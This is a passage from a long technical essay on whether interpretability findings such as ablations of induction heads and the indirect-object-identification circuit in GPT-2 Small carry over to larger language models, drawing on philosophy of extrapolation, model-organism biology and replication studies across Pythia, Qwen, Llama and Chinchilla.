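Philosophers of science have argued about a harder version of this problem in physics. Black holes should give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, that nobody can detect, so researchers look for a similar effect in laboratory fluids that follow similar equations. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) argues that a laboratory result can confirm a claim about black holes if some common factor would make the theories of both systems more likely to be correct, and if researchers are unsure whether that factor is present.

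*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that this assumes the fluid and the black hole are alike in the relevant way. Nobody knows whether they are, and building more laboratory systems will not settle it. On this view, such experiments can show that an effect is possible but cannot confirm anything about the inaccessible system.

*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) concedes a kind of circularity here, but replies that the critics accept other inductive inferences. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) adds that the inference need only assume that the claim about the target is slightly more probable if the common generalisation is true than if it is false.

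The formula supports this reply, since S gives some confirmation of L whenever P(L|S) is greater than P(L|not S). But if the difference is small, so is the confirmation, and the critics are right that an experiment on the source alone can't show how large the difference is. This is much less of an obstacle for language models than for black holes, because researchers can examine some large models directly. They can also run the same ablation in several small models of different designs, and agreement among them would be a reason to raise P(L|S). That reason is weaker if all the small models share something that the large one lacks.

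### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a philosophical study of extrapolation in biology and the social sciences, starts from the fact that a model and its target almost always differ in ways that could matter. One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that this would, oddly, make the inference easier to justify for people who know little about the two systems, because they know of few differences between them.

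Requiring evidence that the same mechanism operates in both systems would strengthen the inference, but it leads to a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Someone who knows enough about the target to be sure that its mechanism is the same may no longer need the model. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple example in which X causes Y in one population by way of Z. A researcher who establishes that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the target has already learned that X causes Y there.

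Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the full mechanism in the model, identifies the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compares the two only at those stages. Late stages that every effect must pass through are especially useful, because any important earlier difference should show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People with more exposure to it had more liver cancer, but hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, was also common among them. Researchers could not ethically give people the poison to find out, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the product then attached to DNA in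 liver cells, which developed an unusual number of mutations of one kind. Human cells grown in the laboratory showed the same kind of mutation. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans. Khosrowi notes that at least one philosopher doubts whether this avoided the circle, given how much the researchers already knew about people.

A similar partial check is possible for induction heads. After ablating them in GPT-2 Small, a researcher could give a larger open model the kind of repeated random text that Olsson and colleagues used and look for the same attention pattern, without ablating anything. A match would make L more probable, though a head can attend to the right place and still contribute little to the answer. If no head in the larger model attended that way, L would be much less probable.

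Steel's full method fits transformers less well, partly because they have few bottlenecks. Since every layer reads from the shared residual stream, a signal can usually bypass any particular head. Everything does have to pass through the stream after the last layer, but comparing two models there amounts to comparing their answers.

The other reason is that the theorem behind the method assumes that different routes from cause to effect do not have opposing effects, as Russo (2009) explains in another review, *Comparative process tracing*. That assumption fails in GPT-2 Small, where the name movers raise the right name's score in the Mary-and-John task and head 10.7 lowers it. A larger model could contain every stage of the route through the name movers and still respond differently when someone ablates them, because the opposing routes are stronger or weaker. Russo also points out that the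 theorem shows only that the cause promotes the effect in the target. Several mechanisms could produce that result, so the researcher still has to find out which one is at work.

Khosrowi raises a different difficulty, that of predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target and so has left no traces to examine there. This is harder than the aflatoxin case, where people had already encountered the poison and developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other. If a charity has never given out mosquito nets in a region, researchers can't tell from existing health data there whether people would hang them over beds or fish with them. A claim about how an existing large model copies text resembles the aflatoxin case, but a claim about a model that nobody has trained yet is a prediction of the harder kind, because there is nothing in the target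 to compare.

Even when a large model is open to inspection, a small one can be useful if searching the large one takes a lot of time or compute. An ablation in GPT-2 Small can narrow thousands of possibilities to a few kinds of component worth testing in the large model. The decisive evidence then comes from those tests. The small model has saved time, but this is different from treating its result as evidence about the large one.

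*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's account the best available but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing. Biology offers some possible examples of such extrapolations.

### Model organisms

Biologists study fruit flies and mice to learn about other species. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish the "representational target" of such research from its "representational scope". The target is the phenomenon under study, such as respiration (a different meaning from that in "target model"). The scope is the range of organisms to which researchers extend the results. It often depends on what Ankeny and Leonelli call "a sort of promissory note", an assumption that the research itself does not establish.

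For the IOI circuit, a claim about how a model chooses the right name could cover GPT-2 Small alone, the GPT-2 family, or every transformer trained on English. The same ablation could be strong evidence for the narrowest claim and very weak evidence for the broadest.

Levy and Currie's *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* describes three ways biologists apply a result to another species. They may look for the same feature in that species directly, using the model organism only as a guide to what to look for. They may rely on broader similarities. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied squid to work out how nerve impulses travel, and suggested that the mechanism was more general because changing sodium and potassium concentrations had similar effects on tissue from many other organisms. Biologists may also rely on shared ancestry, assuming that related species have kept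 the feature since their lines separated.

Broad similarity between a small and a large language model is one reason to expect a result in one to hold in the other. A researcher could check for it by testing whether both models succeed on the same prompts and whether the same change to a prompt misleads both. Shared ancestry is mostly not a reason, because separately trained models each start from random weights and neither inherits its attention heads from the other. (A compressed copy such as DistilGPT2 is a partial exception.) If the same mechanism appears in both, the likely reason is that similar architectures, texts and training objectives led to similar solutions, which biologists would call convergence.

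Levy and Currie's rule of thumb is that more basic mechanisms tend to generalise further. In biology, this is because evolution is less likely to change them. The rule may also hold for language models, but because every training run favours mechanisms that help to predict almost any text, such as copying something that appeared earlier. Choosing between the names Mary and John is a narrower skill, and a larger model may have better ways of doing it.

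Biologists also warn about choosing models for convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports criticism that the standard species represent only a small part of the tree of life, and that researchers who presume their results are general give too little attention to variation between species. GPT-2 Small also became popular largely because it was easy to obtain and study. The same entry gives reasons to doubt that neural networks can serve as model organisms for animals, since the two share no evolutionary history and it is unclear which animals the results would apply to. Two transformers have far more in common than a transformer and a mouse, but researchers still have to specify which transformers their results apply to.

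### What would it mean to find "the same circuit"?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. GPT-2 Small therefore belongs to many groups, including 12-layer models, models trained on web pages and models from OpenAI. A finding might be nearly universal in one group and rare in another, and researchers have no agreed way to choose the group. This is the reference-class problem, and it would make P(L|S) hard to estimate even with a complete record of past tests. Available models are also not a representative sample, since developers mostly train them for particular research or commercial purposes.

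The claim itself also has to make sense in another model. "Heads 9.6 and 9.9 move names" can't transfer as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the same work, the point is that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", or respects in which circuits in two models might match:

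- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are. For example, ablating them changes behaviour in the same way.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head uses the output of a head that attends to the previous token.
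- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of the model's weights or activations.

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary. Correspondence along the other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, and differences along them can be informative. A researcher who predicts that something will transfer should therefore say along which axis, because P(L|S) may be high for one axis and low for another.

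To try this out, Trott studied what may be the simplest specialised heads, "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Trott used four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each, meaning nine training runs from different random starting points. That made 36 models, all trained on the same data. Trott gave each of them English stories at 16 points in its training and calculated a score for every head h:

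Rₕ = average of Aₕ(i, i − 1) over all tokens i after the first

Here Aₕ(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h gives to token i − 1 when processing token i. A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends only to the previous token.

In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve predicting the highest score in a model from the training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models developed 1-back attention somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher scores.

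The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Positions had little in common across model sizes, apart from some tendency for heads to form in the middle layers and for scores to be lower in later ones. Someone who had studied one Pythia model could have predicted fairly well when 1-back heads would appear in another, but not exactly where.

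Trott also compared the models' learning curves in pairs. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated, so the similar time of onset is better evidence of a shared pattern, though 16 checkpoints give only a rough estimate of that time.

The study also doesn't test the functional axis. Trott measured where heads attended but didn't ablate them, so two heads with the same score might contribute differently to their models' predictions. Trott acknowledges this gap, which is serious for anyone who wants to extend an ablation result from one model to another.

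Trott tested an easy case, a very simple head in closely related models. Trott says this was deliberate, because if findings don't generalise here, there is little hope that harder ones will. That is fair, but success in an easy case makes success in a difficult one only slightly more likely.

Another objection is that automated tools may soon find circuits in every new model, so nobody would need to generalise from one to another. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of all the results. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but if large models became easy to examine directly, there would be much less reason to infer facts about them from small ones.

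### How GPT-2 Small differs from a frontier model

The models in Trott's study differed in size and random seed but had the same general design and data. GPT-2 Small and a frontier model of 2026 differ in almost everything except the basic transformer design. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their designs, but Kimi K2's developers have described its design in detail, and it illustrates the main changes since GPT-2.

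- **Size.** Besides having about 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, Kimi K2 has nearly 4,000 attention heads in 61 layers, compared with 144 in 12. A job that one head does in the small model could be spread over many in the large one.
- **Data.** OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. Kimi K2's training used 15.5 trillion tokens, with much more code and mathematics. Different data can reward different methods.
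- **Attention type.** Each head in GPT-2 Small makes its own separate record of every earlier token. Kimi K2's heads work from a shared, compressed record, and some other recent models restrict certain layers to nearby text. GPT-2 Small can handle 1,024 tokens at a time, while current models can handle hundreds of thousands.
- **Expert routing.** Every token in GPT-2 Small goes through the same MLP in each layer. In nearly all of Kimi K2's layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 384 smaller networks called experts, plus one that all tokens share. Ablating one expert therefore directly affects only the tokens that the router sends to it.
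- **Later training.** GPT-2 Small learned only to predict the next token. Developers of frontier models go on to train them to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Counting these differences is a poor way to estimate P(L|S), because some may be irrelevant to a given claim. For example, expert routing replaces MLP layers, so it is an obvious threat to a claim about MLP neurons but a less direct one to a claim that some head attends to the previous token.

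Later training may be the hardest difference to allow for, because it can change how a model performs a task. GPT-2 Small has to choose between Mary and John in a single pass through its 12 layers, whereas a frontier model can first write out who was in the shop and who gave the drink, then read the answer from its own text. Even if the frontier model had an exact counterpart of every name mover, ablating those counterparts might affect its final answer very differently.

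## Which small-model findings have been found again in larger models?

Researchers have found induction heads in a wider range of larger language models than any other mechanism first described in small ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022, including six ordinary transformers that ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. All six developed heads that passed the repeated-random-text test at the same early stage of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

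During that stretch, the models also became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, the gap was under 0.15 nats beforehand and about 0.4 nats afterwards.

Induction heads therefore appeared, with similar timing, across a thousandfold range of model sizes. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the larger models, but another experiment gives some evidence of how much these heads contribute. The researchers altered the architecture so that a single attention layer could match on the preceding token, which normally takes two layers. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The change made less difference in larger models, where other kinds of head might form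 at the same time and contribute to the improvement. Olsson and colleagues labelled their evidence for extending the small-model findings to large models "analogy" and advised caution.

There are signs that induction heads in GPT-2 can work differently from those in small models. An earlier head seems to pass along the position where the current token last occurred, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Searching for induction heads by their behaviour finds both kinds, so it can't show that the mechanism is the same.

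Later work has confirmed that induction heads are common but complicated the claim that they account for most use of context. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, with scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. However, ablating the top induction head had little effect in the GPT-2 family. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Both kinds contributed, but ablating function-vector heads did more harm early in a text, while the harm from ablating induction heads grew with position.

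### Heads that count up

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test uses no prompts. It passes a token such as "Monday" through the first MLP layer, applies the matrix that determines what a head writes, and converts the result into logits. The head succeeds on that token if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. To count as a successor head, it has to succeed on more than half the tokens in eight sequences, including months, letters and the numbers up to 200, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

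The detailed explanation comes from one head, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. Gould and colleagues found ten features in its input that represent the last digit of a token's place in its sequence, so that "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. Swapping one feature for another made the head increment a different number. This worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, counting only swaps to a higher digit, but it failed for days and letters. On ordinary text, the same head helps to complete acronyms. Gould and colleagues report similar number features in other models, but it is unknown whether successor heads elsewhere share this head's other functions.

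### Whole circuits

A circuit is harder to find again than a single head, because its parts also have to interact in the right way. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to look for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 Small. Path patching replaces what one component passes to another with the value from a different prompt and measures the change in the answer. They found that every type of head from the original circuit was active in the larger model.

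One of the negative heads had a different effect in GPT-2 Medium, though. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer, Mary. Its counterpart in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, attends only to the repeated name, John, and lowers John's score instead. Head 19.1 was also the most important head in the circuit. Someone who had ablated the negative heads in GPT-2 Small and predicted the same effect in GPT-2 Medium would have got the direction wrong, even though the circuit as a whole replicated.

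Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the circuit for other tasks. In Colored Objects, a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They had chosen GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does badly at this task, but its accuracy was only 49.6%. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were shared with IOI. When the researchers made four heads that weren't helping behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

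This shows reuse across tasks within one model, not transfer between models. Even that reuse may not hold in GPT-2 Small. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped twelve tasks by how similarly they engage that model's components. Some components mattered for all twelve, but neither IOI nor a task labelled CO, apparently Colored Objects, grouped with any other task.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) covered more sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved stage, they used an automated search to look for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The important types of head appeared at similar points whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name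 movers between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads did not keep their jobs. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, yet the model went on doing the task. To find out whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and scored each one:

score = effect of ablating the heads that should feed the step ÷ effect of ablating everything that could feed it

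In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and the scores for the heads that produce the final answer were above 70%. The scores stayed stable once the circuit had formed. So the algorithm recurred at every size that could do the task, although models with scores just above 50% may also have used other mechanisms.

The circuits differed in their details. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. In Pythia, as in GPT-2 Medium, the heads that suppress names helped with the answer.

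All of these models came from one family with the same training data. That matters because even models of GPT-2 Small's size can differ. For IOI, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that two heads were enough in five models trained from other random seeds, while GPT-2 Small needed three by the same standard.

### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have more often tested several model families at once. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 in which some attention heads identify which of several hidden contexts a sequence belongs to, and induction heads depend on these context heads. The researchers repeated part of the study in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, with random heads as a control. In all four, ablating the context heads impaired both the induction heads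 and the model's predictions.

The fullest positive replication is in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026), which studied how a model learns made-up labels from a prompt. For example, the prompt labels compliments "foo" and complaints "bar" a dozen times, then ends with a new complaint, which the model should label "bar". In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. "Reader" heads later compare the new sentence with these records and copy the label that matches. The readers are turned on by a "gate", a signal that some label has occurred twice, and "brake" heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

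Gao and Gao looked for these parts in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted a result as a replication if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, while a matched control had almost no effect. Effect sizes did not have to match, and they differed by up to a factor of three.

In one test, the researchers changed a single example so that its label followed the wrong kind of sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then copied only the outputs of twenty reader heads from the changed prompt into the original. This reproduced about 60% of the drop in preference in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Copying the outputs of sixteen random heads reproduced less than a tenth of the drop in SmolLM3 and Llama.

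The brakes in Llama would have been easy to miss by ablating one head at a time, because no single ablation changed the model's preference by more than 0.12 nats. Ablating 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. One link did not fully replicate, since ablating the heads that detect repeated labels altered the gate in all three models but changed the answers as expected only in Qwen.

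The same study also compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, searching each from scratch. All four had readers, brakes and a working gate. The brakes' combined effect rose from 0.8 nats in the smallest model to 3.8 at 4 billion parameters, then fell to 3.3 at 8 billion. Gao and Gao had predicted that it would simply grow with size.

More surprisingly, some heads with the same role also had the same layer and head number in different models. Head 22.7 was the strongest brake in both of the smaller models, and the two larger ones had the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest brakes. Since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, separately trained models should not agree like this. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the cause is the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task. If it is either of the first two, the results from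 the four model sizes are less independent than they look.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked a large model's results in smaller ones. It measured how much a model's internal features overlap when a sentence changes script, language or wording. The pattern in a Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters also held at 12 billion and, more noisily, at 1 billion. However, the study compared activity and did not use ablation.

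### Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads across 80 layers and is much larger than the models in the circuit studies above. They examined how it gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to naming that answer's letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller versions therefore had no circuit for this task that researchers could look for in the larger one, so the study tested whether the methods transfer to a larger model.

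The researchers calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer adds directly to the correct letter's logit, relative to the other three letters. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they took those components' outputs from one question and inserted them while the model processed another with a different answer, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter.

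Working out what the parts represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues focused on "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter beside the right answer. They could compress the signals that guide this attention to three dimensions without losing performance, and they guessed that these encode a position, such as "second item in the list". If so, the items' labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed not to contribute at all, though Chinchilla did poorly on that version. The signals evidently combine something general about position with something specific to the letters A to D.

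As part of this mechanism, Chinchilla has heads that collect information about the content of the right answer. Merullo and colleagues found heads with a similar role in the smaller GPT-2 Medium, where they help with the Colored Objects task.

### Are mechanisms messy at every size?

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, guessed from the Chinchilla work that mechanisms are "pretty messy at all scales", in which case researchers may as well study them in small models, where experiments are much faster. The Chinchilla analysis had taken months of manual work. A reply to Nanda's post suggests that size might not matter because a model can use an answer's position, its letter and the number of wrong answers before it all at once, and so doesn't need one clean rule.

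Mechanisms in small models are messy. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also handles acronyms, and self-repair complicates ablations even in GPT-2 Small. A mechanism can be messy because one head has several functions or because many heads share a function, but only the sharing of functions has been tested much across model sizes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

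| Model | Heads ablated, IOI | Heads ablated, repeated random text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Model family made more difference than model size. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in Qwen2.5 that makes several attention heads share some of their computations, but concedes that the families also differ in training.

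There are other reasons to doubt that explanation. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for IOI was in the first layer, where an ablation can disrupt everything that follows, whereas Venkatesh's control was a head from a middle layer. Qwen3-4B also uses grouped-query attention, yet Gao and Gao found about ninety readers in it and no single head whose removal worsened the result by more than 0.14 nats. The measurements can also conflict. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although it had the highest induction score of the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*.

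Within a model family, mechanisms seem to spread out somewhat as models grow. Gao and Gao's strongest reader accounted for 22% of the preference for the right answer at 0.6 billion parameters and 15% at 8 billion, and the circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced became larger. This gradual change is reasonably consistent with Nanda's guess. The practical half of the argument seems even stronger, because according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), manual analysis of individual heads becomes infeasible at about 70 billion parameters.

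Even so, two models can be messy in different ways. Studying GPT-2 Small can teach researchers to expect backups and heads with several functions, and help them develop methods for dealing with both, but it doesn't show which backups or functions a larger model has. Researchers also couldn't have studied the letter-choosing circuit in the smaller Chinchilla models, because those models couldn't do the task. Nanda's argument is therefore a good reason to develop methods on small models, but a weaker reason to expect a particular mechanism to transfer.

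### Is this a fair sample?

Many of these successes are repeated tests of a few findings, and they are not a random sample of small-model findings. Tigges and colleagues say they chose tasks that were simple enough for small models and that others had already studied. Venkatesh chose circuits that earlier work supported. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most replicated task in the field.

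Those findings also concern basic skills, such as copying a phrase or continuing a numbered list, which should recur more often than most. The evidence for recurrence is weaker in a less familiar case, the distinction between living and non-living things. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the attention heads that four models need for this distinction. In GPT-2 Small, they mostly followed word position. In Llama-3.2-3B, they clearly relayed information from one word to another. Gemma-3-4B needed only two heads, and those in Qwen3-4B were hard to interpret. Heads with different attention patterns can still do equivalent work, so these results don't prove that the models use different algorithms, but they don't show that the models share a circuit either.

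None of the studies described here used ablation or patching to find a known small-model circuit again in a model with more than 8 billion parameters. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), most direct work on finding circuits has used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper cites two studies as notable signs of continuity across model variants, but Tigges and colleagues traced circuits only up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Lieberum and colleagues had no smaller circuit to compare with theirs.

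Successful replications also don't show how often larger models have a mechanism that the small one lacks, which affects how much a small-model finding adds. Researchers seldom look for such cases, but at least one is known. Pythia-70M never learned the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but larger Pythia models did, and they use the familiar algorithm.

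## Which ablation results change with model size or architecture?

GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large can all copy a repeated passage almost perfectly, and all three have induction heads. Yet ablating the five strongest induction heads destroys 60.8% of this ability in GPT-2 Small, 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports this contrast together with a result that points the other way: ablating a wider group of heads destroys more than 90% of the ability in all three. (The author is not the Wang of the 2022 IOI study.)

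### Five heads and the group around them

Wang's test text repeats a block of 128 random tokens, as in the test by Olsson and colleagues. GPT-2 Small's average loss is 12.61 nats in the first block and 0.21 in the second, where it can copy from the first. Wang calls the difference of 12.40 nats the induction gain and measures how much of it an ablation removes. The strongest induction heads in each model are those that attend most to the right place in the first block. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest heads with averages raised the second-block loss from 0.21 to 7.65 nats in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.20 to 0.62 in GPT-2 Medium.

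To find the wider group, Wang used the models' weights instead of their behaviour. Each head writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and later heads read from the stream through matrices R. For each pair of an earlier and a later head, Wang calculated

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of R's squared entries. C is zero if the later head ignores everything that the earlier one writes, and it rises as the two use more of the same directions in the stream. Wang linked the pairs with exceptionally high scores and divided the heads into groups with a standard clustering algorithm. One group in GPT-2 Small has 30 heads, including all five induction heads and two of the three name movers. Wang repeated the procedure from scratch in five other models and ablated the group that held most of the induction heads.

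| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
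| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

Each percentage is the share of the induction gain that ablation destroyed. The random sets are the same size as the whole group. A figure above 100% means the model did worse on the copy than on the original block.

GPT-2 Medium is the clearest case. Ablating a group of an eighth of its heads removes nearly all of the copying, while ablating random sets of the same size has little effect. The evidence from GPT-2 Large is weaker because the group contains a quarter of the model's heads, and ablating random sets of that size removes at least a fifth of the gain. Ablating the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which indicates severe general damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the group fills so much of some layers that half of the layer-matched "random" heads had to come from the group, so only the last column is a useful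 control for that model.

Redundancy may explain why the top five heads matter so little in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the rest of the group removes 75.4% of the gain, and ablating the top five as well removes 93.4%. The top five therefore account for 18 percentage points of the gain when the other heads are ablated but only 4.7 when they are intact, which is consistent with the other heads compensating for them. Wang's selection method may also play a part, because it ranks heads by attention alone and the top five may not be the five that contribute most.

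A third possible explanation is that five heads are a smaller share of a larger model. They make up 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 Large. This can't be the whole explanation, because five heads are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B, and ablating them there still removes 41.3% of the gain. That is a modest drop from 60.0% in Pythia-160M, given that Pythia-2.8B has about 17 times as many parameters. By contrast, the effect almost vanishes in GPT-2 Medium, which is only three times the size of GPT-2 Small.

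Ablation results can differ widely between two models of the same size. The five induction heads in GPT-Neo-125M seem to matter about as much as those in GPT-2 Small, but ablating 32 random heads from the same layers destroys 97.1% of the gain. Without these random-head controls, GPT-Neo would have looked like a successful replication. Wang treats the model as a caveat and suggests that its residual stream is fragile, with 43% of the variation in a single dimension.

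### Does redundancy grow with size?

In an older study, *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of ablating a fixed number of heads by removing an increasing share of the heads from all four sizes of GPT-2. They ranked the heads by how much each changed when they trained the model further on descriptions of a picture used in dementia testing, then removed equal numbers from the top and bottom of the ranking. Larger models had to lose a disproportionately larger share of their heads before their predictions became comparably worse. Li and colleagues compare this with cognitive reserve, the idea that some people's brains withstand more damage before symptoms appear.

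Redundancy appears to grow with size in the GPT-2 family, but the pattern is less consistent in Pythia, where Venkatesh measured how many heads had to be ablated to destroy 80% of a skill. For copying, the count rose from 22 to 28 heads between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but fell from 5.7% to 2.7% as a share of all heads. For recalling facts, such as the capital of France, the trend depended on which facts Venkatesh tested. When each model was tested on the facts it knew, the count fell from 135 heads at 160 million parameters to 36 and then 4 in the two larger models. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, it fell from 135 to 50 and then rose to 93.

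The count for Pythia-6.9B was either 4 or 93, depending on which facts were in the test. Such a large difference within one model makes it hard to infer a trend across three models. The two studies also measure different things. One first removed the heads whose removal does the most damage, which shows how concentrated a skill is, while Li and colleagues removed important and unimportant heads together.

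### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Wang also tried an ablation that doesn't depend on choosing heads. The residual stream in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers at each position, which one can picture as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Wang looked for two directions in that space that many heads use and that carry information about a token's position more than its identity. (Copying relies on position, because the model has to find the place just after an earlier occurrence.) If the columns of V are the two directions, the ablation replaces the stream x with

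x − VVᵀx

before every layer and before the final output. This removes whatever the stream holds along those two directions and leaves the rest alone.

The deletion removed between 82% and 96% of the induction gain in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Pythia-6.9B. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Wang excluded GPT-Neo, where random deletions alone removed 60% to 98%. As with the groups of heads, the method carried over between models, but Wang had to find the directions again in each one. The method also changed slightly, because GPT-2 stores position information in a matrix that Wang could read directly, whereas for Pythia Wang had to get it from the model's activations on random text.

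This is one of the most consistent ablation results across sizes, but it doesn't mean the same thing in every model. The deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 Small and 1.3 in GPT-2 Large, but by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost nearly all ability to predict text and would be expected to fail at copying too. The claim that these directions matter especially for copying is plausible for the two GPT-2 models but has little support in Pythia.

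### One task in three models of the same size

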